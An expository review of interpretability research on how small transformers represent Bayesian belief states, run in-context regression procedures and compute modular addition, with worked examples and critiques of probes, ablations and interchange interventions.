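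## Looking inside the network for the quantities the ideal solution needs

An ideal solution usually needs only a few quantities computed from the data. For example, forecasting the next draw from the urn requires only the number of draws and the number of ones. An investigator who has derived the ideal solution therefore knows what to look for in the network's activations, though not how the network would encode it. Researchers have looked most often for the belief state.

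### The belief state of a two-state machine

A hidden Markov model generates data from a state that nobody observes directly. Suppose the model has two states, A and B. At each step it emits a 1 with probability 0.8 if it is in A and 0.3 if it is in B, and otherwise emits a 0. It then switches states with probability 0.1.

The belief state is the posterior over the hidden state, given the observations so far. With two states, one number specifies it, the probability of A. If this probability starts at 0.5 and the machine emits a 1, the ideal predictor makes three calculations.

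1. Bayes' rule raises the probability that the machine was in A to (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5), or 0.727.
2. The machine may then have switched, so the probability that it is in A now is 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1, or 0.682.
3. The forecast for another 1 is 0.682 × 0.8 + 0.318 × 0.3, or 0.641.

The next update starts from 0.682 and doesn't need the earlier observations. Counting ones and zeros was enough for the urn, but it would not be enough here because the order matters. A 1 followed by a 0 gives A a probability of 0.404, while a 0 followed by a 1 gives it 0.505.

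The same method works for any number of states. Let *b* be the list of their probabilities, and let *T*ₓ be a table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of emitting *x* and moving from state *i* to state *j*. After observing *x*, the new belief state is

*b*′ = *bT*ₓ / (sum of the entries of *bT*ₓ)

which combines the first two calculations above.

### Finding the geometry of belief states

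In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on sequences from a machine called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. The state stays the same 90% of the time, and each state emits its own most likely token 85% of the time. They trained the transformer only to predict the next token and never gave it the hidden states.

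With three states, every belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. Plotting the belief states for all possible sequences produces a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Looking for this fractal inside a network is a demanding test because the network is unlikely to produce such an intricate shape by accident.

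The researchers looked for the fractal in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. In this network the list has 64 numbers. For each input they recorded this list, *a*, and calculated the exact belief state, *b*. They then used linear regression to find the weights *W* and constants *c* that made

*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*

as accurate as possible. A model like this, which an investigator trains to read a quantity from a network's activations, is called a probe.

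The probe recovered the fractal from the final layer with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. It did almost as well when the researchers fitted it to 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states, so that each activation was paired with the wrong state, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone doesn't explain it.

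However, Mess3 has a weakness as a test. Its belief states and next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a probe for one will also find the other. The two-state machine has the same problem, since its forecast is always 0.3 plus half the probability of A.

Distinguishing belief states from next-token forecasts requires a process in which different belief states give the same forecast. Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that repeatedly emits a 0, a 1 and then a random bit. After 01, the next token must be the random bit. After 10, the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a 50% chance of being a 1, but the token after that is certain to be a 0 in the first case and has a 75% chance of being a 1 in the second. A predictor that kept only its forecast would lose information needed one step later.

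Their second experiment used a process of this type, which emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast. Distances between the belief states accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations of them, while distances between forecasts accounted for 31%. So the network kept information that it didn't need for its next forecast.

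The probe found these belief states only in the combined activations of all the layers, not in any single layer. This makes sense for a transformer, because its last layer only has to produce the next forecast, and later positions can get other information from earlier layers.

The result depends partly on which hidden Markov model the investigator chooses, since infinitely many can generate the same sequences. Shai and colleagues use the belief states of a minimal one. Good prediction also does not require a linear code, so the linear code found in trained networks is an empirical finding. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

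### Belief states in large language models

Large language models can learn to predict the output of these machines from a long prompt, although they are not trained to do so. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov models. Most of these machines were new designs, so their output is unlikely to have been in the language models' training data.

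The models' forecasts improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 tokens and then levelled off. The researchers trained a separate probe for each sequence, using only the last 5,000 positions. At the best layer, the probes explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states. Probes trained on shuffled or random belief states explained almost none. On Mess3, which again served as a check, linear probes found no more information about belief states than about forecasts, as expected.

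These probes could easily overfit, because one of the models has 4,096 activations at each position and the researchers fitted each probe to only 1,000 positions. Testing on other positions was therefore essential. The researchers chose the test positions at random from the same sequence, which could have made the task easier, but testing on a separate stretch or a new sequence gave similar results for three of the four families of machine.

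The behavioural results were less impressive. For four representative machines, the most closely studied model's forecasts were about as accurate as those of a predictor that looks only at the last 4 to 11 tokens. The activations contained enough information for better forecasts, so the models apparently didn't use everything a probe could find.

### Updating beliefs in parallel

Knowing that a transformer encodes the belief state doesn't explain how the transformer computes it. The ideal update goes one token at a time, since each belief state depends on the one before. But a transformer layer processes all positions at once, so it can't use its result at one position to compute its result at the next.

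Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head assigns that position and the earlier ones nonnegative weights that sum to one. The head computes a vector from each of these positions and adds the weighted average of these vectors to the residual stream. A feedforward block then processes each position separately.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, asked what the ideal update would become under these constraints. Let *S* be the current hidden state and *z*₁ to *z*_*d* the tokens so far. Their modified update is

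P(*S*) + Σ [P(*S* | *zᵢ*) − P(*S*)]

It starts with the probabilities before any observations. It calculates how far each token alone would shift them, then adds up the shifts. No shift depends on any other, so a layer can compute them all at once.

In the two-state machine, a 1 at the latest step raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.682, a shift of 0.182. A 1 at the step before shifts it by 0.8 times as much, or 0.145, because the machine has had another chance to switch states. The modified update gives the right answer for one token but overshoots after that.

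| Observations | Exact probability of A | Modified update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| 1, 1 | 0.781 | 0.827 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.841 | 1.037 |

The last value isn't even a possible probability. If attention computes this sum, something later in the network has to correct it.

Piotrowski and colleagues tested the idea on one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. As predicted, the activations after the feedforward block formed the fractal of the exact belief states, while those after attention formed a different one.

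The theory also predicts the attention weights. If *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states, a token's effect is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with every step. With *x* at 0.15, attention should be multiplied by 0.55 for each step back, whatever the tokens are. The trained network's weights closely followed this pattern. The vectors that the head averaged formed three clusters, one for each token, which pointed towards the corners of a triangle, as the theory predicts.

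Another prediction is that a transformer needs at least two attention heads to model machines that switch state often. When *x* is 0.5, the machine never stays in the same state, and the factor is −0.5. A token is then evidence against its associated state one step later and evidence for it two steps later. A single head can't reproduce this alternation because its attention weights can't be negative. Two heads can, if their vectors point in opposite directions and they attend to alternate positions. In experiments, one-head transformers learned an incomplete geometry and made worse forecasts, while two-head transformers learned the predicted solution.

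This is better evidence about the procedure than a probe could provide, because the theory predicted the attention pattern, the directions of the vectors and the number of heads. But at the first two positions, the token embeddings (the vectors that enter the layer) point in the opposite direction to the one predicted, and the researchers don't know why. The fit also gradually worsens as each token reveals more about the state. The account has no equation for the feedforward block's correction, so it explains the first half of the computation much better than the second.

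### Measuring inference against known posteriors

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, claim more broadly that small transformers carry out exact Bayesian inference and that different layers do different parts of it. They trained networks on tasks they call "Bayesian wind tunnels", which have known posteriors and too many possible hypotheses to memorise.

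In one task, a random rule pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. The network sees some of the pairs and has to predict the output for a new input. The ideal prediction gives every unused output the same probability, so after 16 pairs the four remaining outputs each have probability 1/4, and the entropy is 2 bits. Another task uses a new five-state hidden Markov model for every sequence and describes that model at the start. A third tests whether the network can recall an item when given its partner.

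For the first two tasks, the researchers measured the average difference between the entropy of the network's prediction and the entropy of the ideal prediction. They compared transformers with a plain feedforward network and with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and Mamba, which carry a fixed-size summary from one token to the next.

| Network | Error on pairing rules (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Accuracy on recall |
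|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | Chance |

Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes, and retrieving an item by its content. They say that transformers have all three, Mamba mainly has the first two, and LSTMs have only the first.

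The paper's best evidence for a general procedure comes from sequences longer than those used in training. A transformer trained to make 20 forecasts per sequence had an average error of 0.029 bits when making 50, and the error grew smoothly past the training length. A network with attention disabled in its top two layers did nearly as well at 20 forecasts but had an error of 1.79 bits at 50.

Some of the other numbers are hard to accept. The text gives an error of 0.000075 bits for the transformer on hidden Markov models, about 650 times smaller than the figure in the table. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the table's use of a smaller network, but the sizes they report are nearly the same, at 2.7 million weights for that network and 2.68 million for the more accurate one.

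Entropy is also an incomplete measure, since a network could spread its forecast evenly over four wrong outputs and still have an entropy of 2 bits. The researchers therefore also checked the full forecasts. For hidden Markov models, they report an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, of 0.018. Under Pinsker's inequality, a divergence that small allows a distance of at most 0.0074, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or measure something else.

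It is also unclear what the networks were trained to output. One passage says they predict the next observation, and another says they predict the posterior over hidden states. If the second is right, it is much less surprising that they represent that posterior.

The claim about LSTMs is probably too general. Shai and colleagues cite work by Keenan Pepper, which found that recurrent networks represent belief states when trained on a single process. The LSTMs may have failed here because they had to read a new machine's description for every sequence, not because they can't carry a belief forward. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their results describe what each network learned under their training method, not what it could learn.

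### The claimed division of labour between layers

According to Agarwal and colleagues, the first layer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers eliminate the hypotheses that the evidence rules out, and the last layers make the probabilities more precise. They base this account mostly on the pairing task.

In the first layer, the vectors that attention uses to identify different inputs are closer to perpendicular than random vectors, with an average overlap of 0.052 instead of 0.082. Attention is spread widely in early layers and becomes more selective in later ones. Removing any layer increases the error more than tenfold, and removing one head in the first layer harms performance unusually badly.

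This evidence fits the three-stage account, but it also fits others. Removing a layer gives the later layers inputs unlike any they had in training, so the error would probably rise whatever the removed layer did. The pairing task also has a simpler solution than eliminating hypotheses one by one. The network can predict the output for a new input just by finding the outputs that have already appeared and giving them a low probability.

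The evidence for the last stage is the weakest. The trained network's activations lie along a curve ordered by the posterior's entropy. But when every input is new, that entropy depends only on how many pairs the network has seen, so a network that tracked its position in the sequence would produce a curve in the same order without representing uncertainty.

Two of the same researchers later found a clear limit to these abilities. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) gave a transformer pairs of numbers from 0 to 15, with a rule linking the numbers in each pair. Half the time the rule was a rotation, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15. Otherwise it was an arbitrary pairing. Two pairs consistent with the same rotation raise the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 0.938, because an arbitrary rule would match the rotation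 on the second pair only 1 time in 15.

The network's entropy error was 0.12 bits with ordinary numbers. The error was 1.28 bits when every sequence used new symbols for the numbers and gave the symbols' order at the start, and a network 112 times as large did no better. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever the symbols are, so the posterior alone wouldn't predict this failure. The network succeeded again when the new symbols stayed the same across sequences. It had apparently learned to do arithmetic with particular symbols, which is an algorithmic-level fact about its representations.

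### Three ways to fit a line

Linear regression is useful for comparing procedures because several well-known ones reach the same ideal answer. In the earlier example with one data point, where *x* and *y* are both 1 and the noise has variance 0.25, ridge regression estimates a slope of 1/1.25, or 0.8. A network could compute this estimate in at least three ways during a single pass.

The first is gradient descent on the slope, with each layer making a small correction. (This leaves the network's own weights unchanged.) Starting from a slope *w* of 0 with a step size of 0.4, each step replaces *w* with

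*w* + 0.4 × (1 − 1.25*w*)

which halves the remaining error.

A higher-order method also uses the curvature of the loss, which is 1.25 here. Newton's iteration improves an estimate *v* of 1/1.25 without doing any division, by replacing it with

*v* × (2 − 1.25*v*)

In this example *v* is also the estimated slope. Each step squares the proportional error, so 50% becomes 25%, then 6.25%, then 0.4%.

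| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.797 |

The third way is to calculate Σ*xy* and Σ*x*² + 0.25 and divide the first by the second. With several inputs, this means solving a set of equations. The intermediate steps needn't give steadily better answers, so estimates read from successive layers might stay poor and then improve suddenly.

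Gradient descent and Newton's iteration differ more when the inputs have very different scales. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another. After five steps of size 0.1, gradient descent has 59% of its error left in the shallower direction. Newton's iteration, starting from an estimate of 0.1 for both inverses, reaches that level between its second and third steps and has 3% left after five.

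In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention, can carry out one step of gradient descent. Their deeper trained networks did better than plain gradient descent, apparently by also correcting for curvature. In *What Learning Algorithm is In-Context Learning?* (2023), Akyürek and colleagues found that shallow networks made predictions like those of gradient descent, while deeper ones were closer to ridge regression or ordinary least squares. In *Transformers Learn Higher-Order Optimization Methods for In-Context Learning* (2023), Fu and colleagues compared the estimates from successive layers with successive steps of gradient descent and Newton's iteration. The estimates improved much faster than those of gradient descent and at about the rate of Newton's iteration, with each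 middle layer equivalent to roughly three Newton steps.

Plain gradient descent, at one step per layer, describes a single simplified layer well but deeper networks poorly. The evidence for Newton's iteration specifically is weaker, because the number of steps per layer is fitted to the data and other methods that use curvature could improve at a similar rate. Dalal and colleagues add that showing a transformer can run a learning algorithm doesn't show that its inference is quantitatively Bayesian.

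Even when a network's forecast differs from the ideal solution's, more than one procedure can explain it. Four steps of gradient descent give a slope of 0.75, and so does closed-form ridge regression that assumes a noise variance of one third. To distinguish them, we need to test the network on more datasets or examine its intermediate layers.

A network that forecasts a whole distribution also needs a measure of the slope's uncertainty. In the example, if slopes have a prior variance of 1, the posterior variance is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. Newton's iteration already computes 1/1.25, but gradient descent on the slope doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to forecast the whole distribution, and its average divergence from the ideal was 0.034, compared with 0.22 for a feedforward network. Gradient descent on the slope alone can't explain that result, but the network might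 compute the uncertainty without Newton's iteration.

### What a probe can and cannot show

A successful probe shows that an investigator can recover a quantity from the activations, but not that the network uses it. Suppose one unit's activation always equals the probability of A in the two-state machine, but all its outgoing weights are zero. A probe would recover the belief state perfectly, even though deleting the unit wouldn't change the network's forecasts.

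Real networks can contain unused information for a more ordinary reason. A belief state is a function of the tokens so far, and activations carry a lot of information about those tokens. The modified update is a weighted sum over the tokens, so a linear probe could compute it from a network that stored only the last few. For short sequences, the result would be close to the exact belief state, even though the probe had computed it rather than the network.

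Balcells and colleagues trained probes to recover the belief states of an observer who wrongly assumed that a different machine from the same family had produced the sequence. These probes were more accurate than the correct belief states alone could explain. It would still be odd to conclude that the model tracks the beliefs of every mistaken observer whose beliefs a probe can recover.

Better controls can rule out some of these explanations. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares trained networks with an untrained one, which shows how much a probe can recover from the architecture and the input alone. It also requires the states found in the activations to follow one another as the process predicts. For instance, in the two-state machine, a probe that reads 0.682 should read 0.781 after another 1 and 0.404 after a 0.

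A failed probe is inconclusive too. Shai and colleagues would have missed the 36 belief states if they had probed one layer at a time, and a linear probe can miss a quantity that the network encodes in a curved shape. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) suggests that this happens in Llama 3.2 when it infers the mean and spread of a series of numbers from its prompt.

Shai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether their network used its belief states to carry out Bayesian updates. Balcells and colleagues and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) go further by changing the encoded belief and measuring the effect on the network's forecasts.

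## Proposing a procedure and testing whether the network runs it

A probe can find a quantity that the network never uses. To find out whether a network runs a particular procedure, an investigator has to write down the steps, predict the effect of disturbing one of them, and then disturb it. Much of what researchers know about doing this comes from small networks trained on modular addition.

Addition modulo *p* uses the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 and wraps around like a clock. If a total is *p* or more, you subtract *p*. Modulo 7, for example, 3 + 6 is 9 − 7, or 2.

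There is almost no uncertainty at the computational level for this task, because every question has one right answer and a researcher can check the network on all 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. But many procedures would give the right answers, as with 27 + 15, so the open question is which one the network uses.

### Adding angles

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113 and studied its weights to find out how it answered the rest. They concluded that it turns each number *a* from 0 to *p* − 1 into the angle 2π*ka*/*p* on a circle. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, is the number of times the sequence goes round the circle. The procedure has four steps.

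1. Replace *a* and *b* with the cosines and sines of their angles.
2. Find the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using the identities cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.
3. Give each candidate answer *c* a score of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is highest when *c* is right.
4. Repeat this for a few frequencies, add up the scores, and choose the candidate with the highest total.

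The procedure doesn't need to subtract *p*, because a full turn ends where it started. Modulo 7 at frequency 1, the number 3 is at 154° and 6 is at 309°. Their angles add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle for 2.

| Candidate answer to 3 + 6 | Score at *k* = 1 | Score at *k* = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
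| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Frequency 1 alone would give the right answer, 2, but its score would be only 0.38 higher than its neighbours' scores. With both frequencies, the margin is 1.60. The extra frequencies matter much more modulo 113, where frequency 1 alone would give a margin of only 0.0015. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

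### Evidence for the trigonometric procedure

The procedure predicts what the researchers should find at each stage. The network's embeddings of the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, including the five above. The researchers looked just before the output for the cosine and sine of the combined angle at each of those five frequencies, and the formula accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in each. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all 1.4 million combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*.

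They then kept only the ten directions in the activations that carried these cosines and sines, and the loss halved. When they instead removed those ten and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that comes from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

Some of the other results are less impressive than they sound. When Nanda and colleagues restricted the neurons' activations to the terms that the procedure needs, the loss fell by 77%, but it started at only 0.00000024, so the network was already giving nearly all the probability to the correct answer each time. The test shows that the network doesn't need the discarded terms, but the size of the improvement means very little.

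The proposed procedure also helped to explain how the network learned. The network fitted its training pairs early, but did badly on all other pairs for thousands of passes through the data. Its accuracy on those pairs then rose suddenly, a pattern known as grokking. By tracking the five frequencies, the researchers found that the procedure had developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on the other pairs barely moved. That accuracy rose only afterwards, as the network lost what it had memorised.

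This is strong evidence about which quantities the network uses near the end of the computation, but weaker evidence about how it combines the two angles.

### Averaging instead of adding

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another way to do that step. They call the procedure above the Clock and the new one the Pizza. They trained two transformers on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every position the same weight, so it could not multiply one number's cosine by another's.

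The Pizza procedure puts *a* and *b* on a circle too, but then takes the point halfway between them. All the pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. Finding the right line takes absolute values instead of products, and a network's simple units can compute absolute values easily. The score for each candidate is

|cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| · cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

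The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as *a* and *b* move towards opposite sides of the circle. The second is the Clock's score. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the distance is 0.22 at frequency 1 and 0.90 at frequency 2, so the right answer scores 1.12 in total. For 1 + 1, which has the same answer, both distances are 1 and the total is 2. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 2 in both cases.

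So a researcher can distinguish the procedures by how the scores vary, even though both always pick the right answer. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the right answer's score depended on *a* − *b*, on a scale where 0 means it depends only on *a* − *b* and 1 means it doesn't depend on *a* − *b* at all. The value was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

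*The Clock and the Pizza* also compares the effects of small changes to the two embeddings. In the Clock, the effect of changing *a*'s embedding depends on *b*. For 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, adding 0.1 to the cosine for 3 lowers the right answer's score by 0.09, while adding 0.1 to the cosine for 6 raises it by 0.06. The Pizza uses only the midpoint of the embeddings, so the same change to either has the same effect. The average similarity between the two effects was 99% for the network with constant attention and 33% for the other.

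In a further test, they removed everything from the embeddings except one circle. The Pizza formula predicts that the network with constant attention should then fail when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other. It did fail on those inputs, and its overall accuracy was 33%. The ordinary network's accuracy didn't depend on *a* − *b*.

With one circle left, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores of the network with constant attention. The Clock formula accounted for 75%, although the network wasn't running the Clock. A good fit to one formula is weak evidence that a network runs it unless the researcher has also tried the alternatives.

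The embeddings of that network contained three more circles, whose spacing would suit the pairs that the main circles handle worst. On their own, these circles gave only 17% accuracy, and they made little difference to the final answers. An investigator who saw them in the embeddings might have made them an important part of the proposed procedure.

Many networks fit neither description neatly. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, with some possible hybrids in between. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had embeddings that passed their test for circles. They left the other networks' procedures for later work.

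### Does the Clock exist?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the two original networks and argued that both run the same procedure. If attention had added the angles, as in the Clock, every pair with the same sum should land on the same point of a circle. They examined the values entering the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping neurons by frequency. In both networks the pairs filled a disc, as midpoints would, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. The neurons of the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when *a* and *b* were close, which was meant to distinguish a Pizza from a Clock.

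They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. This is good evidence against the idea that attention does the multiplication. It is weaker evidence against the claim by Nanda and colleagues that attention and the neurons compute the combined angle together, because the neurons could still compute it after receiving a disc. It also doesn't overturn the finding by Zhong and colleagues that one network's output scores depended on *a* − *b* far more than the other's, because two networks can start with the same geometry and process it differently.

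### Shuffles, matrices and cosets

Addition modulo *p* is one of a larger family of problems that involve combining two elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five objects. Doing one shuffle and then another is equivalent to doing a single shuffle, and a network can learn to predict which one.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a procedure for combining two elements *a* and *b* of any finite group. In this procedure, the network represents *a* and *b* as matrices (square tables of numbers) and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer *c* by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes *c* and adding up the diagonal. The correct *c* gets the highest score because the final product is then the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. For addition modulo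 *p*, the matrices are rotations, and the score is 2cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*), which is twice the trigonometric score.

In a network trained on the 120 shuffles, two sets of matrices accounted for 85% of the variation in the scores, and removing the other 15% left the loss unchanged. Networks with different random starting weights used different sets of matrices and learned them in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues therefore claim only that networks share a general method, and warn that interpreting one network isn't enough to understand the others.

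Researchers disagree even about the general method the networks use. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) reports that networks trained on shuffles use cosets instead. In addition modulo 6, the cosets for remainders after division by 3 are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. A unit that responds equally to 0 and 3 and to nothing else detects multiples of 3 but doesn't distinguish between them. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) argues that both accounts missed much of the internal structure, and proposes a third that combines them. Each team supported its account with ablations or other interventions, so passing such tests did not settle which account was right.

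### An approximate Chinese remainder theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, try to bring these accounts together. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets someone replace one large problem with several small ones. To add 8 and 11 modulo 15, you can divide the total, 19, by 3 and by 5, which leaves remainders of 1 and 4. The numbers below 15 that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, so it is the answer.

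This works because 15 is 3 × 5. A prime number such as 7 or 59 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets. A neuron that follows a wave at frequency 2 modulo 6 responds equally to 0 and 3, which form an exact coset. At the same frequency modulo 7, it responds to 0 with a strength of 1 and to 3 and 4 with a strength of 0.62. The neuron responds similarly to these three numbers, although they aren't equivalent.

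The earlier example, 3 + 6 modulo 7, follows the same pattern. The scores at frequency 1 are positive for 1, 2 and 3, and those at frequency 2 are positive for 2, 5 and 6, so only the answer, 2, is in both sets. On this account, every network picks out a few approximate cosets that contain the answer and combines them, whether by adding angles or by averaging points.

The account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, a theorem in the paper guarantees that with probability at least *ρ* the right answer beats every other by more than *δm*, provided that the number of frequencies *m* satisfies

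*m* > [2 ln *n* − 2 ln(2 − 2*ρ*)] / [ln(π/*δ*) − 1]

where *n* is the modulus. With *ρ* at 0.9 and *δ* at 0.1, five frequencies are enough modulo 59 and nine are enough modulo 5,900. Multiplying the modulus by 100 adds only four.

McCracken and colleagues trained feedforward networks and transformers with one to four layers, and the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. One-layer networks that receive the numbers directly, without learned embeddings, were an exception. In earlier work, they had used all 29 possible frequencies modulo 59, while transformers used a handful. Adding either a second layer or learned embeddings sharply reduced the number, which helped explain why the earlier results differed.

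They also replaced neurons with the waves that the account predicts. Accuracy stayed at 100% in feedforward networks of every depth, over a wide range of training conditions. In transformers, simple waves in *a* and *b* were enough only for the first layer, and later layers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. When the modulus was 66, a composite number, the networks tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as expected of a method resembling the Chinese remainder theorem.

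Later work found related structure in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator trained on pictures of the numbers also combines periodic features through trigonometric identities.

The unifying account covers more networks than the Clock or the Pizza because it leaves out how a network combines *a* and *b*, which is where those two differ. Whether something this general still counts as an algorithm is disputed. McCracken and colleagues don't know why an extra layer reduces the number of frequencies so much, or how many neurons each frequency needs. Their evidence comes from addition, and they rely on the earlier work on cosets to extend the account to shuffles.

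### Swapping activations between inputs

Removing a quantity shows whether the network needs it, but many procedures might need the same quantity. A more specific test, called an interchange intervention, is to replace the quantity with its value on another input.

The test belongs to a framework called causal abstraction. The investigator writes the proposed procedure as a set of variables, such as *a*, *b* and their combined angle, and maps each variable to part of the network's activations. The investigator can then use the procedure to predict the network's output after any swap. If the network's outputs match these predictions over many swaps, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network.

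Suppose the investigator runs the network on 3 + 6 modulo 7 and gets 2. She then runs it on 5 + 6, copies the activation that stands for *a*, and puts it into the run on 3 + 6. If the network runs the proposed procedure, the answer should change from 2 to 4, since 5 + 6 is 11 and 11 − 7 is 4.

This swap is a useful check on the mapping but a poor test of the procedure. If the activation is the embedding of the first number, swapping it is the same as changing the input from 3 to 5. Any accurate network will then answer 4, including one that uses a lookup table.

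A better test swaps something that only the proposed procedure would contain. Just before the output, the trigonometric procedure has a separate part for each frequency. If the investigator copies only the frequency-1 part from 5 + 6 into the run on the other input, the frequency-1 scores will be highest for 4 and the frequency-2 scores highest for 2. The two sets of scores add up to 0.10 for 4, 0.78 for 2 and 1.25 for 5. The network should therefore answer 5, which is wrong for both inputs.

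A well-chosen swap can also distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. The sum 0 + 4 has the same answer as 5 + 6, but 0 and 4 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so the Pizza's frequency-1 part would be much weaker than for 5 + 6.

| Copied into the run on 3 + 6 | Clock's answer | Pizza's answer | Lookup table's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation for *a*, from 5 + 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| The frequency-1 part, from 5 + 6 | 5 | 5 | No such part |
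| The frequency-1 part, from 0 + 4 | 5 | 2 | No such part |

These predictions come from the ideal formulas with equal weights on the frequencies. A real network weights its frequencies unequally, so the investigator would have to measure the weights before making the prediction.

Even a well-chosen swap can mislead if the rest of the network reacts to it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately stops a bird from singing, but a bird whose region is permanently damaged soon recovers its song. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits, so its effect didn't reveal what the region itself contributes. Similarly, when a researcher removes an attention head from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input.

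Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish between showing that a component matters and showing what it does. They recommend stating the operation the component performs and predicting which later quantities should change, by how much, and which should stay the same. In the swap above, for example, the frequency-2 part should stay the same. If it changed too, the answer 5 would be much weaker evidence.

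### Several procedures can pass the same test

Even perfect test results may not single out one procedure. One procedure could compute *s* = *a* + *b* modulo 7 and output it. Another could compute *t* = 3(*a* + *b*) modulo 7 and then multiply by 5, again modulo 7. Both always give the right answer, because 3 × 5 is 15, which is 1 modulo 7. But their intermediate values differ. For 3 + 6, *s* is 2 and *t* is 6, and for 5 + 6, *s* is 4 and *t* is 5.

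Each value of *s* corresponds to exactly one value of *t*, so any activation that encodes one also encodes the other. Every swap that changes *s* from 2 to 4 also changes *t* from 6 to 5, and under both procedures the output should become 4. Swapping this variable therefore cannot show which procedure the network runs. Even if the procedures differ only in notation, they differ at Marr's algorithmic level, because he treated the choice of notation as part of that level.

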